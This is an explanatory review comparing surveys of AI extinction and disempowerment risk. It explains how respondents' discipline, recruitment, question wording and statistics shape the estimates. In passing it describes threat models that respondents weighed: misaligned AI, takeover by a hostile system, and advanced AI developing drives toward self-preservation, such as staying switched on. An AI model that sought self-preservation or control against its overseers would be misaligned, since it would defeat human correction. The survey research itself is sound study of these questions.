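# How AI risk estimates differ with the discipline and recruitment of the people asked

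## The groups, the questions and the size of the spread

For more than a decade, researchers have asked experts and forecasters how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe or human extinction, and when machines will match people at most or all kinds of work. There are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, so respondents give subjective probabilities, which express how strongly they believe something will happen. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ between studies by a factor of ten to a hundred, and estimates of when human-level AI will arrive differ by decades. These differences roughly match differences in the kind of people who answered.

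Two results show how wide the spread is. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 "superforecasters" (people with records of unusual accuracy) and 80 experts on various threats to humanity made forecasts and argued over them for four months. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, according to the summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. In February 2026 the median respondent among people attending a meeting of AI safety leaders put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 at 25%, which is 66 times as high. The surveys differed in more than the people asked. The 2026 question included disempowerment as well as extinction, covered any cause rather than only AI, and came after more than three further years of fast progress in AI.

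### What each group knows about

An estimate of the risk of extinction from AI combines several judgments, and no profession covers all of them. According to Hadshar, the tournament's teams argued about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, whether it would be misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), whether people would hand it control of critical systems, and whether it would have any practical means of killing everyone.

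Machine learning researchers build AI systems, so their knowledge bears most directly on what AI will be able to do and how soon. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of them, with answers from 2,778 people with recent papers at six leading venues. Grace and colleagues caution that these respondents are experts in AI research but are not known to be unusually skilled at forecasting.

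AI safety specialists are people whose main work is reducing risks from advanced AI, either through technical research on alignment (getting systems to pursue the goals people intend) or through policy. They have spent the most time on misalignment, but they also chose that work, often because the danger already worried them, so it is hard to tell how much of their concern comes from what they have learned since. The same ambiguity exists among ordinary AI researchers. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% to extinction or a comparable disaster, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. The higher figure may be the better forecast, since more thought presumably improves forecasts, or it may reflect that worried people think about the subject more.

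Economists study how firms adopt a technology and how it affects wages and growth, which bears on how much control people will give to machines. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) observe that economists often consider both the fear of extinction and the hope of explosive growth greatly exaggerated. Growiec and Prettner, also economists, instead argue that competition will push firms to leave more and more decisions to AI until people can no longer take back control of them.

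Biosecurity and security experts know about the means of mass killing and the defences against it. Sceptics in the tournament pointed to the logistical difficulty of reaching millions of people in remote places, while the more worried participants cited engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. A specialist in either weapon can judge that dispute better than a programmer can. But "security expert" is a broad label. The 111 respondents in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* include former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the US National Security Council. They know how governments behave in a crisis, but probably few of them have worked with pathogens.

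Superforecasters do not share a field of expertise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of a superforecaster as someone who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in at least one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public site for geopolitical forecasts. Superforecasters are skilled at weighing evidence and turning it into sensible probabilities. They earned their records mostly on short-range political and economic questions, and Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that their skill carries over to technical subjects or to events decades away.

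The tournament called the other group "domain experts", meaning participants whose field matched the risk in question. For the AI questions these were AI experts, and about 30 of them answered.

### Discipline, recruitment and acceptance

"Who was asked" can mean a respondent's discipline, the field they trained in or work in. It can also mean the recruitment source, which is how a study found its panel, such as through author lists, referrals, open calls, conference guests or a forecasting company's roster. A third meaning is self-selection, since only some of the people invited agree to take part.

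Recruitment alone can change a group's estimate substantially, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a discipline has 1,000 members, of whom 100 are worried and would put the risk at 20%, while the other 900 would put it at 1%. One study surveys 100 members chosen at random. About ten of them are worried, so the median is 1%. Another study invites 100 members who attended a conference on AI risk. Sixty of them are worried, so the median is 20%. The medians differ by a factor of twenty only because the studies recruited different members of the same discipline.

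Suppose a third study invites all 1,000 members, and 30% of the worried members reply but only 5% of the rest. It receives 30 answers of 20% and 45 answers of 1%. The median is still 1%, but the mean is 8.6%, when it would have been 2.9% had everyone answered. This error is called nonresponse bias. It arises when people who reply hold different views from those who do not, and inviting everyone does not prevent it.

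Such a list of everyone who could have received an invitation is called a sampling frame. Grace and colleagues had a clear one, made up of about 21,800 names from the six venues. They found 18,459 working email addresses and received answers from 15% of them. To reduce the chance that people's opinions would determine whether they took part, they paid $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They also compared samples of responders and non-responders on public traits, and found that researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Reweighting, which counts the answers of under-represented people more heavily, can correct that kind of imbalance, but not a difference in worry that is unrelated to employer, region or citation count.

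Many expert panels have no sampling frame, which is a list of the population to sample from. Pew Research Center weights its survey of the American public to match the known make-up of the population, but leaves its survey of AI experts unweighted because nobody knows the make-up of the AI expert population.

Some studies choose people for their opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI. The concerned side, all of them domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical side, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. These estimates differ by a factor of 167, far more than those of superforecasters and AI experts did in the tournament. Choosing people this way is good for finding out why they disagree, but it gives little evidence of how far apart typical superforecasters and AI experts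 are.

### What counts as the outcome

The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, and AI extinction as AI wiping out humanity or reducing the population below 5,000. The superforecasters' median estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, which is 5.6 times their estimate for extinction. Changing the threshold therefore changed the estimate almost as much as changing the group did.

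Other studies use different thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 million people, roughly one-eightieth of the tournament's threshold at today's population. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked the same panel of experts about both a low and a high threshold. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median for the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid.

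Disempowerment means a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Several surveys count it together with extinction. Grace and colleagues, for example, asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". If AI systems ran the world while eight billion people lived on, that would count under this question but not under the tournament's question about extinction. Someone who thinks a takeover is fairly likely but extinction is very unlikely could consistently answer 20% to the first question and 1% to the second. "Existential catastrophe" is also broader than extinction. Growiec and Prettner use "existential risk" for any threat to humanity's long-term potential, including survival in a permanently and drastically worse condition.

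Questions about dates have the same problem. Surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list eight in use and define it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They add that AI researchers usually forecast when a capability will first exist, whereas economists forecast when it will change the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

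People can give very different answers to questions that mean almost the same thing. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116.

### Medians, means and ratios

Answers about small risks are skewed because nobody can go below zero, most people answer near the bottom of the scale, and a few answer very high. If seven people answered 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 70%, the median, or middle answer, would be 5%. The mean would be 16.9%, because the two highest answers make up most of the total. Raising the last answer from 70% to 95% would increase the mean to 20.4% and leave the median unchanged. Real data are similar. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median for extinction or disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Comparing one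 study's median with another's mean can therefore produce a threefold gap even when the two groups gave identical answers.

The median is better for comparing groups because it describes the typical respondent and extreme answers have little effect on it, but it also doesn't show those answers. A panel with a median of 1% may include a minority who answered 50%, and that minority may matter to someone deciding how much to spend on precautions.

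For the distance between two medians, subtraction works badly. The tournament's AI experts gave extinction by 2100 a median of 3%, against 0.38% for the superforecasters. The difference is 2.62 percentage points, the same as between 50% and 52.62%, although the experts think the disaster about eight times as likely and the other pair practically agree. Ratios capture this, and the base-10 logarithm of the ratio turns it into a length:

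gap = log₁₀(3 ÷ 0.38) = log₁₀(7.9) = 0.90 orders of magnitude.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two groups whose estimates differ tenfold are 1.0 apart, and two that differ a hundredfold are 2.0 apart. Unlike ratios, these distances can be added. The superforecasters' 0.38% is 0.90 orders of magnitude below the AI experts' 3%, which is another 0.92 below the safety leaders' 25%, for a total of 1.82. We can therefore ask how much of a gap comes from who was asked and how much from the question. Zero has no logarithm, so answers of 0% need separate treatment. Ratios also understate disagreement near the top of the scale, where 50% and 99% differ only by a factor of about two.

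### Why the studies are hard to compare

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the highest figures. It surveyed people who came to a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. The wording was nearly the same as in the survey of AI researchers, and the median answer fell in the band from 40% to 60%.

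| Respondents | Date | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment; no end date | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
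| Harvard audience surveyed by Kestin and Soares | March 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development goes on unimpeded | 40–60% band |

Only the top two rows share a question and a date, so theirs is the only gap that could come entirely from the difference in people. Those two groups differ in recruitment as well as discipline, since the superforecasters were selected for their accuracy and the AI experts were not. Any other two rows differ in the outcome, the year or both, as well as in the people. The answer scale also differs, because the Harvard audience chose among bands while the AI researchers wrote in a number. Kestin and Soares list self-selection, wording, scale and date as possible reasons why their audience gave so much higher estimates than the researchers.

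Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked the question. Those who first saw example odds of rare events gave far lower estimates. The difference is more than three times the gap, in orders of magnitude, between the superforecasters and the safety leaders. Grace and colleagues think that quantitative training might reduce this effect among AI researchers, but their survey did not test it.

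## Surveys of published machine learning researchers

Survey teams usually recruit machine learning researchers through their publications. They collect authors' names from the proceedings of leading AI conferences, find their email addresses and send each person a private link to a questionnaire. Participants don't need a recommendation, and the team knows exactly how many people it invited. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has used this design since 2016 for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Grace and colleagues' survey is the 2023 round of that survey.

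### The 2023 survey

Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences or in one journal. To test the effect of payment, they first offered $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money responded at a much higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone. They also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. Their response rate of 15% is normal for a list of this size. An older analysis of 199 surveys suggests a rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitees.

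To keep the questionnaire to about 16 minutes, the team gave each person a random selection of the questions. Everyone saw a question that asked them to divide 100% among five possible long-run impacts of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Among the 2,704 people who answered it, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. Each person also received one of three versions of a question specifically about extinction or disempowerment. The main version had no end date, and the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The other two versions had medians of 5% and 10%.

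Individual researchers disagreed widely, even though these medians were steady. On the main extinction question, half of respondents answered 5% or less. The middle half of answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents answered 19% or more.

The dates for HLMI require more processing. Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 60 years. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve through each person's points and average the curves year by year. For the 1,714 people who answered, the average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Because 2047 comes from the averaged curve, it may differ from the date a typical respondent would name. It also combines answers to two ways of asking the question, one of which produced a 50% date 17 years away and the other 34.

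### Earlier and later rounds

The AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists as early as 1973, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

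The AI Impacts surveys used nearly the same questions in each round, so their results can be compared more closely over time. The forecast year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the last two rounds. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome stayed at 5% across all three rounds. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The 2022 round covered only NeurIPS and ICML, but the broader 2023 sample probably does not explain the change, since Grace and colleagues found that respondents from those two conferences answered much like the full 2023 sample.

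In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed researchers from the same two conferences for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They invited all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings, and 524 (20%) responded. They defined human-level machine intelligence a little less strictly, as machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060, and their median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. The team also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers could be matched, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant in a group this small.

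Researchers who published at the same two conferences, asked almost the same question, gave median estimates of 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2022. The highest and lowest medians differ by a factor of 2.5, or 0.40 orders of magnitude. If repeated samples from one recruitment source can differ by that much, a gap of similar size between two studies is weak evidence that they reached different kinds of people.

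AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024, but in the organization's October 2025 *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, still described the results as "coming soon". The latest published answers at that point were from autumn 2023. Grace also discusses a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had 53% more respondents than hers but a response rate of 4%. Grace thinks they did not make clear how they chose the people to invite. She is comparing a rival survey with her own, but the response rates support her point that a larger sample is not necessarily better.

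### Differences among the respondents

Region divides respondents more reliably than any other trait, at least on dates. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined, and Grace and colleagues found a statistically significant gap between Asia and North America in all three rounds. Zhang and colleagues found a significant gap in the same direction. They report that the Asian group expected a 49% shorter wait for human-level AI than the North American group, but the coefficient in their regression (−0.472 on a logarithmic scale) corresponds to about 38%. They also warn that testing many traits at once makes some chance findings likely, and that none of their results remains significant after correcting for this. The main evidence for a real regional difference in dates is therefore that it recurs across surveys.

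For extinction or disempowerment, the median was 10% among those who had studied in Asia and 5% among those from North America and Europe. The evidence for this difference is weaker, because all the regional groups had a median of 5% for "extremely bad" on the five-outcome question. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of the answers changes.

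Most other traits made little difference:

- **Employer.** Researchers in academia and in industry both gave extinction or disempowerment a median of 5%.
- **Seniority.** Time in the field had no significant effect on HLMI dates, and seniority had little effect on the probability of an extremely bad outcome.
- **Citations.** Neither Grace and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues found that heavily cited researchers expected human-level AI significantly sooner or later than others.
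- **Gender.** Women generally put less weight on both extremes, good and bad.

The evidence on subfields is thinner. Conferences are a rough proxy for subfields, and NeurIPS and ICML authors gave answers similar to those of the full sample, which suggests no large differences between subfields. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey of people who publish on computational linguistics, in which 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of a target population of 6,323 took part, and agreeing that a catastrophe is plausible is not the same as giving its probability, so this result cannot show whether language researchers worry more or less than other machine learning researchers.

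How much respondents had thought about the subject mattered about as much as their region. On the extinction questions, the median was 9% among those who had thought about it a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it a little, as the previous section noted. The 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues also splits the five-outcome question this way. It reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an "extremely bad" outcome more than a 10% chance, but elsewhere it reports that the same group's median was 5%. Both can't be true if they describe the same answers, so the extinction medians are a safer guide to the size of the effect. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned, which gives some support for the direction of the effect.

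AI Impacts draws a different conclusion from the respondents who had thought little about the subject. They chose options such as "It has come up in conversation a few times", so few of them can have answered the survey out of concern about extinction. Their median was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so an influx of people worried about extinction cannot explain the headline figure.

The largest of these ratios between subgroups is two, or 0.30 orders of magnitude, while the estimates of the superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament differed by 0.90 orders of magnitude. Differences in employer, seniority or country among published researchers are therefore too small to explain a tenfold gap between panels, although researchers may also differ in ways these surveys did not record.

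### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Surveys that recruit only from lists of published authors cannot show how estimates change with the recruitment source. Two early polls hint that the source may matter, though their questions differed as well as their audiences. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marking fifty years of AI, 81% of those who voted thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave even odds of AI doing Nobel-level research by 2045.

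In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent the same questionnaire to four groups. The first group had attended a conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of them did no technical work, and many doubted claims of easy progress. The second group had attended two conferences in Oxford on AGI and its risks. The third was members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers, and the fourth was the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

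Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire defined HLMI as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a lower bar than AI Impacts later set. They then asked how likely it was that, within 30 years of HLMI, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions, which they call superintelligence. Finally, they asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist and to divide 100% among five outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

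| Group | Responses | Response rate | Even odds of HLMI (median) | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | "Extremely bad" outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers and theorists of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conference attendees | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

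The groups' dates lie within ten years of each other, but the probabilities of catastrophe given by the AGI attendees and the Greek association differ by a factor of four. Disagreement about whether HLMI will ever arrive should not explain this gap, because everyone was asked to assume that it would. Part of the gap may come from different expectations about superintelligence. The AGI attendees thought it very likely to follow HLMI, while the most cited authors gave it no better than even odds.

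Müller and Bostrom describe the contrast as one between "theoretical" groups, meaning the two sets of conference attendees, and "technical" ones. The "theoretical" label fits the AGI attendees poorly, since by Müller and Bostrom's own description the vast majority of them did technical work. The AGI attendees and the most cited authors were both mainly technical, yet their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed by a factor of three. The AGI attendees and the philosophers did different kinds of work, but both had come to conferences that Müller or Bostrom had helped to organise or host, and their estimates differed by a factor of only 1.3. In this survey, how people were recruited was associated with a larger difference in estimates than the kind of work they did.

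That reading needs some caution. The AGI attendees had chosen a particular research programme, and people who think general AI is achievable and momentous are more likely to attend a conference on it. Both groups of conference-goers knew who was running the survey, and the invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. The samples are also very small. With 29 respondents, one person moving from 0% to 100% shifts the mean by 3.4 points.

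Later surveys of published authors, however, make the pattern look less like an accident. On nearly the same five-outcome question, the mean probability given to "extremely bad" was 7% in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 14% in the 2022 AI Impacts survey and 9% in the 2023 one. With the Greek association at 6% and the most cited authors at 8%, the means for all the groups recruited through publication or professional membership fall between 6% and 14%. The means for the two groups recruited through conferences on the theory and future of AI are 18% and 24%.

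The mix of groups also affected the headline result. Müller and Bostrom report that the experts gave about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. The combined probability of those two outcomes was 36% among the AGI attendees, who supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and 35% among the philosophers, but 21% among the most cited authors and 19% in the Greek association. If Müller and Bostrom had surveyed only published AI researchers, they would have reported about one in five.

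### Breadth and expertise

The main advantage of an author list is that researchers do not need a view about extinction to be on it. It includes people who have hardly considered the matter and would never volunteer for a panel on it. It is also a known sampling frame, so a team can draw a fresh sample from the same source a few years later. Of the four groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey, only the most cited authors come close to representing AI research as a whole, and they were older and more senior than most academics.

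Recruiting from six venues still largely misses engineers at companies that publish little, including some who work on the most advanced systems. The respondents had spent a median of five years in their area of AI.

A more serious limit is that expertise in machine learning covers only part of what is needed to estimate extinction risk. In 2023, only 10% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Knowing the technology may well help researchers spot such misunderstandings, but estimating the risk takes other knowledge too.

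Respondents also spent little time on their answers, with sixteen minutes for the whole questionnaire, whereas participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had four months. Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 206 participants, about 7% of those who attempted the questions about dates, because these participants gave a lower probability that a milestone would be reached by a later year than by an earlier one. Estimates of extinction risk can't be checked for this kind of error, and a quick guess of 5% looks the same in the data as an estimate of 5% that took a month to work out.

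## Surveys of AI safety specialists

Lists of paper authors include few people who work full time on the dangers of AI. Survey teams instead recruit these people through the organisations that employ them or the events they attend, and so decide who counts as a specialist. Four surveys have asked such groups how likely a disaster is, and the median answers range from 5% to 30%.

### The 2026 summit survey

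The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in work on existential risk. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and many of them regard AI as one of the most pressing dangers. In February 2026, before that year's meeting, the organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?"

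Fifty-nine respondents agreed to have their answers published. Their median answer was 25% and their mean was 34.1%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Answers between 20% and 29% were the most common, but nine people answered 70% or more. The lowest answer, 5%, equals the median that AI Impacts found among published AI researchers in 2023.

Some of the spread comes from the wording, since two people who expected the same future could give quite different answers. One respondent put the probability of extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. A third asked how much control most people have over their lives now.

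Respondents also estimated when AGI would arrive, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone had adopted it. The median year for a 50% chance was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Among the 48 people who also gave a year for a 25% chance, the median was 2030. Published researchers' combined forecast in 2023 was 2047, but they answered more than two years before this survey and were forecasting HLMI, which is a higher bar.

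People who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher probability of disaster, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. Most of the disagreement among these specialists must be about what happens once AGI exists, or about what counts as disempowerment.

The organisers warned that respondents were a self-selected group, probably weighted towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated work. They said that publishing only the answers of people who consented added further bias. When the results came out, one critic in the field estimated that the circle from which the organisers drew their guests represents perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The critic also objected that, before the poll, attendees had received memos by prominent members of that circle.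 An organiser accepted that the guests shared a broad outlook but thought that many had answered before reading the memos. The objection about the memos applies mainly to the survey's questions on priorities, since the memos argued for more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power.

Inviting a wider range of people would not necessarily have lowered the median risk estimate. Another commenter named several schools of thought outside the core circle, including academic machine learning researchers, who are usually less worried about AI, and staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who are usually more worried.

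### Specialist estimates since 2008

The oldest comparable figure comes from before AI safety was much of a profession. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) informally surveyed participants at an Oxford conference on threats to civilisation. The median estimates were 5% for superintelligent AI causing human extinction before 2100 and 19% for extinction from any cause. Participants also gave a median of 5% to AI killing at least a billion people, so the typical participant apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone. For nuclear war, the medians were 10% for a billion deaths and 1% for extinction. Sandberg and Bostrom report neither a sample size nor a response rate. They excluded blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high.

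By 2020 enough people worked in AI safety to be surveyed by employer. For *Survey on AI Existential Risk Scenarios* (2021), Carlier, Clarke and Schuett wrote to 135 people, mostly at a dozen organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) answered. The survey mainly asked how a catastrophe would happen if there were one. Respondents spread their probabilities widely across five scenarios, which included takeover by a single hostile system, war and deliberate misuse. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%. Respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

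The published summary leaves out the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, but a member of the team gave it in an online discussion of a similar survey. The median estimate was 10% and the mean was 23%. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%.

For *"Existential Risk from AI" Survey Results* (2021), Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee, contacted about 117 people who worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and three other organisations, or who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four (about 38%) replied. Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for each of two reasons. The median answer was 20% for humanity having done too little technical safety research, and 30% for AI systems not having done what the people deploying them intended.

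| Survey | Date of answers | Responses | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | July 2008 | Not reported | Superintelligent AI causes extinction before 2100 | 5% | Not reported |
| Carlier and colleagues | August 2020 | 75 (56%) | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger | May 2021 | 44 (about 38%) | Future drastically worse because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended | 30% | About 40% |
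| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | 59 (rate not reported) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The gap between the two middle surveys is hard to explain. They took place nine months apart and drew on several of the same organisations. Carlier and colleagues asked about a broader outcome, one that included war and misuse, so their respondents should have given the higher figure. Instead, they gave a figure a third as high as the other survey's.

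MIRI staff may explain some of the difference between the two surveys. They were 5 of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, and 1 of the 43 who told Carlier and colleagues. The MIRI respondents' median on the second question was 70%, compared with 26% at OpenAI. But when Bensinger excluded MIRI staff and everyone who had not named an employer, the median was still 26%.

The answer scale may have mattered more. Bensinger's respondents wrote in a number, while those in the other survey chose from a list that began at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. Bensinger argued that such a list makes low answers look normal. Both teams also thought that knowing Bensinger considered the risk high may have influenced some respondents.

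It is unclear whether specialists' estimates have changed, because no team has put the same question to the same kind of specialist twice. The summit's median of 25% was higher than the 2020 survey's 10% but slightly lower than the 2021 survey's 30%. Those two surveys were less than a year apart, yet their medians differ by a factor of three, so the medians are too noisy to show a trend of that size. Even insiders can misjudge the field's views. In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a probability above 10% to an outcome close to the one in his first question. In 2021, 11 of the 19 respondents who came closest to that description (58%) did so.

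### A panel of 272 risk experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) surveyed a larger and more varied group. The 272 participants came from 37 countries. To qualify, they needed either two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. About 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at frontier AI companies. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see how others answered and why, and may revise their answers.

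The survey team invited people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. Of the 826 people invited in these two ways, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The team also sought participants through professional networks and posted a public form on which experts could nominate themselves. These last two methods have no response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the messages or the form.

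Participants considered 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content to misaligned AI. For each risk in their area of expertise, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. If organisations and governments added no new safeguards, the mean estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. It was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With cost-effective safeguards, the first two figures fell to 12%, and the figure for misaligned AI fell from about 17% to 9%.

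These numbers are weak evidence about extinction risk, because a single very expensive cyberattack could reach the $100 billion threshold without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those were for a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people. The format may also have raised the answers. A participant with no firm view who spread the points evenly would have given "catastrophic" 20%, and even with safeguards in place no risk on the list received less than 5%.

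Saeri and colleagues compare ratings across the 24 risks but not between engineers and policy advisers, or between invited experts and volunteers, so their study cannot show whether discipline or recruitment affected the ratings. They warn that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They also note that people rated only the risks they specialised in, which may be the ones that worry them most. The number of raters therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. In the one question where everyone chose three top concerns from the full list, no more than 27% of the panel chose any single risk.

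### Selection or knowledge

There are two main explanations for specialists' high estimates. The first is that people who already expect disaster are more likely to enter the field. The essay *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raised this about the survey by Carlier and colleagues, which went to people already working on AI safety and governance rather than to AI experts in general. The second is that studying the arguments raises people's estimates, and other researchers would give similar numbers if they had done the same reading.

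How much weight the specialists' estimates deserve depends partly on whether their median of 25% mostly reflects who joined the field or knowledge that other groups lack. Even if reading raised their estimates, the higher estimates are not necessarily better, because a one-sided or mistaken literature can also persuade people.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, by Severin Field, is the most direct attempt to measure the link between knowledge and concern. In 2024 or shortly before, Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that Field was taking part in.

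Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The AI safety terms were the alignment problem, scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), instrumental convergence (the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on) and coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed). 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name.

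The respondents' opinions formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the second saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The "tool" group knew the safety terms less well and wanted AGI sooner. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

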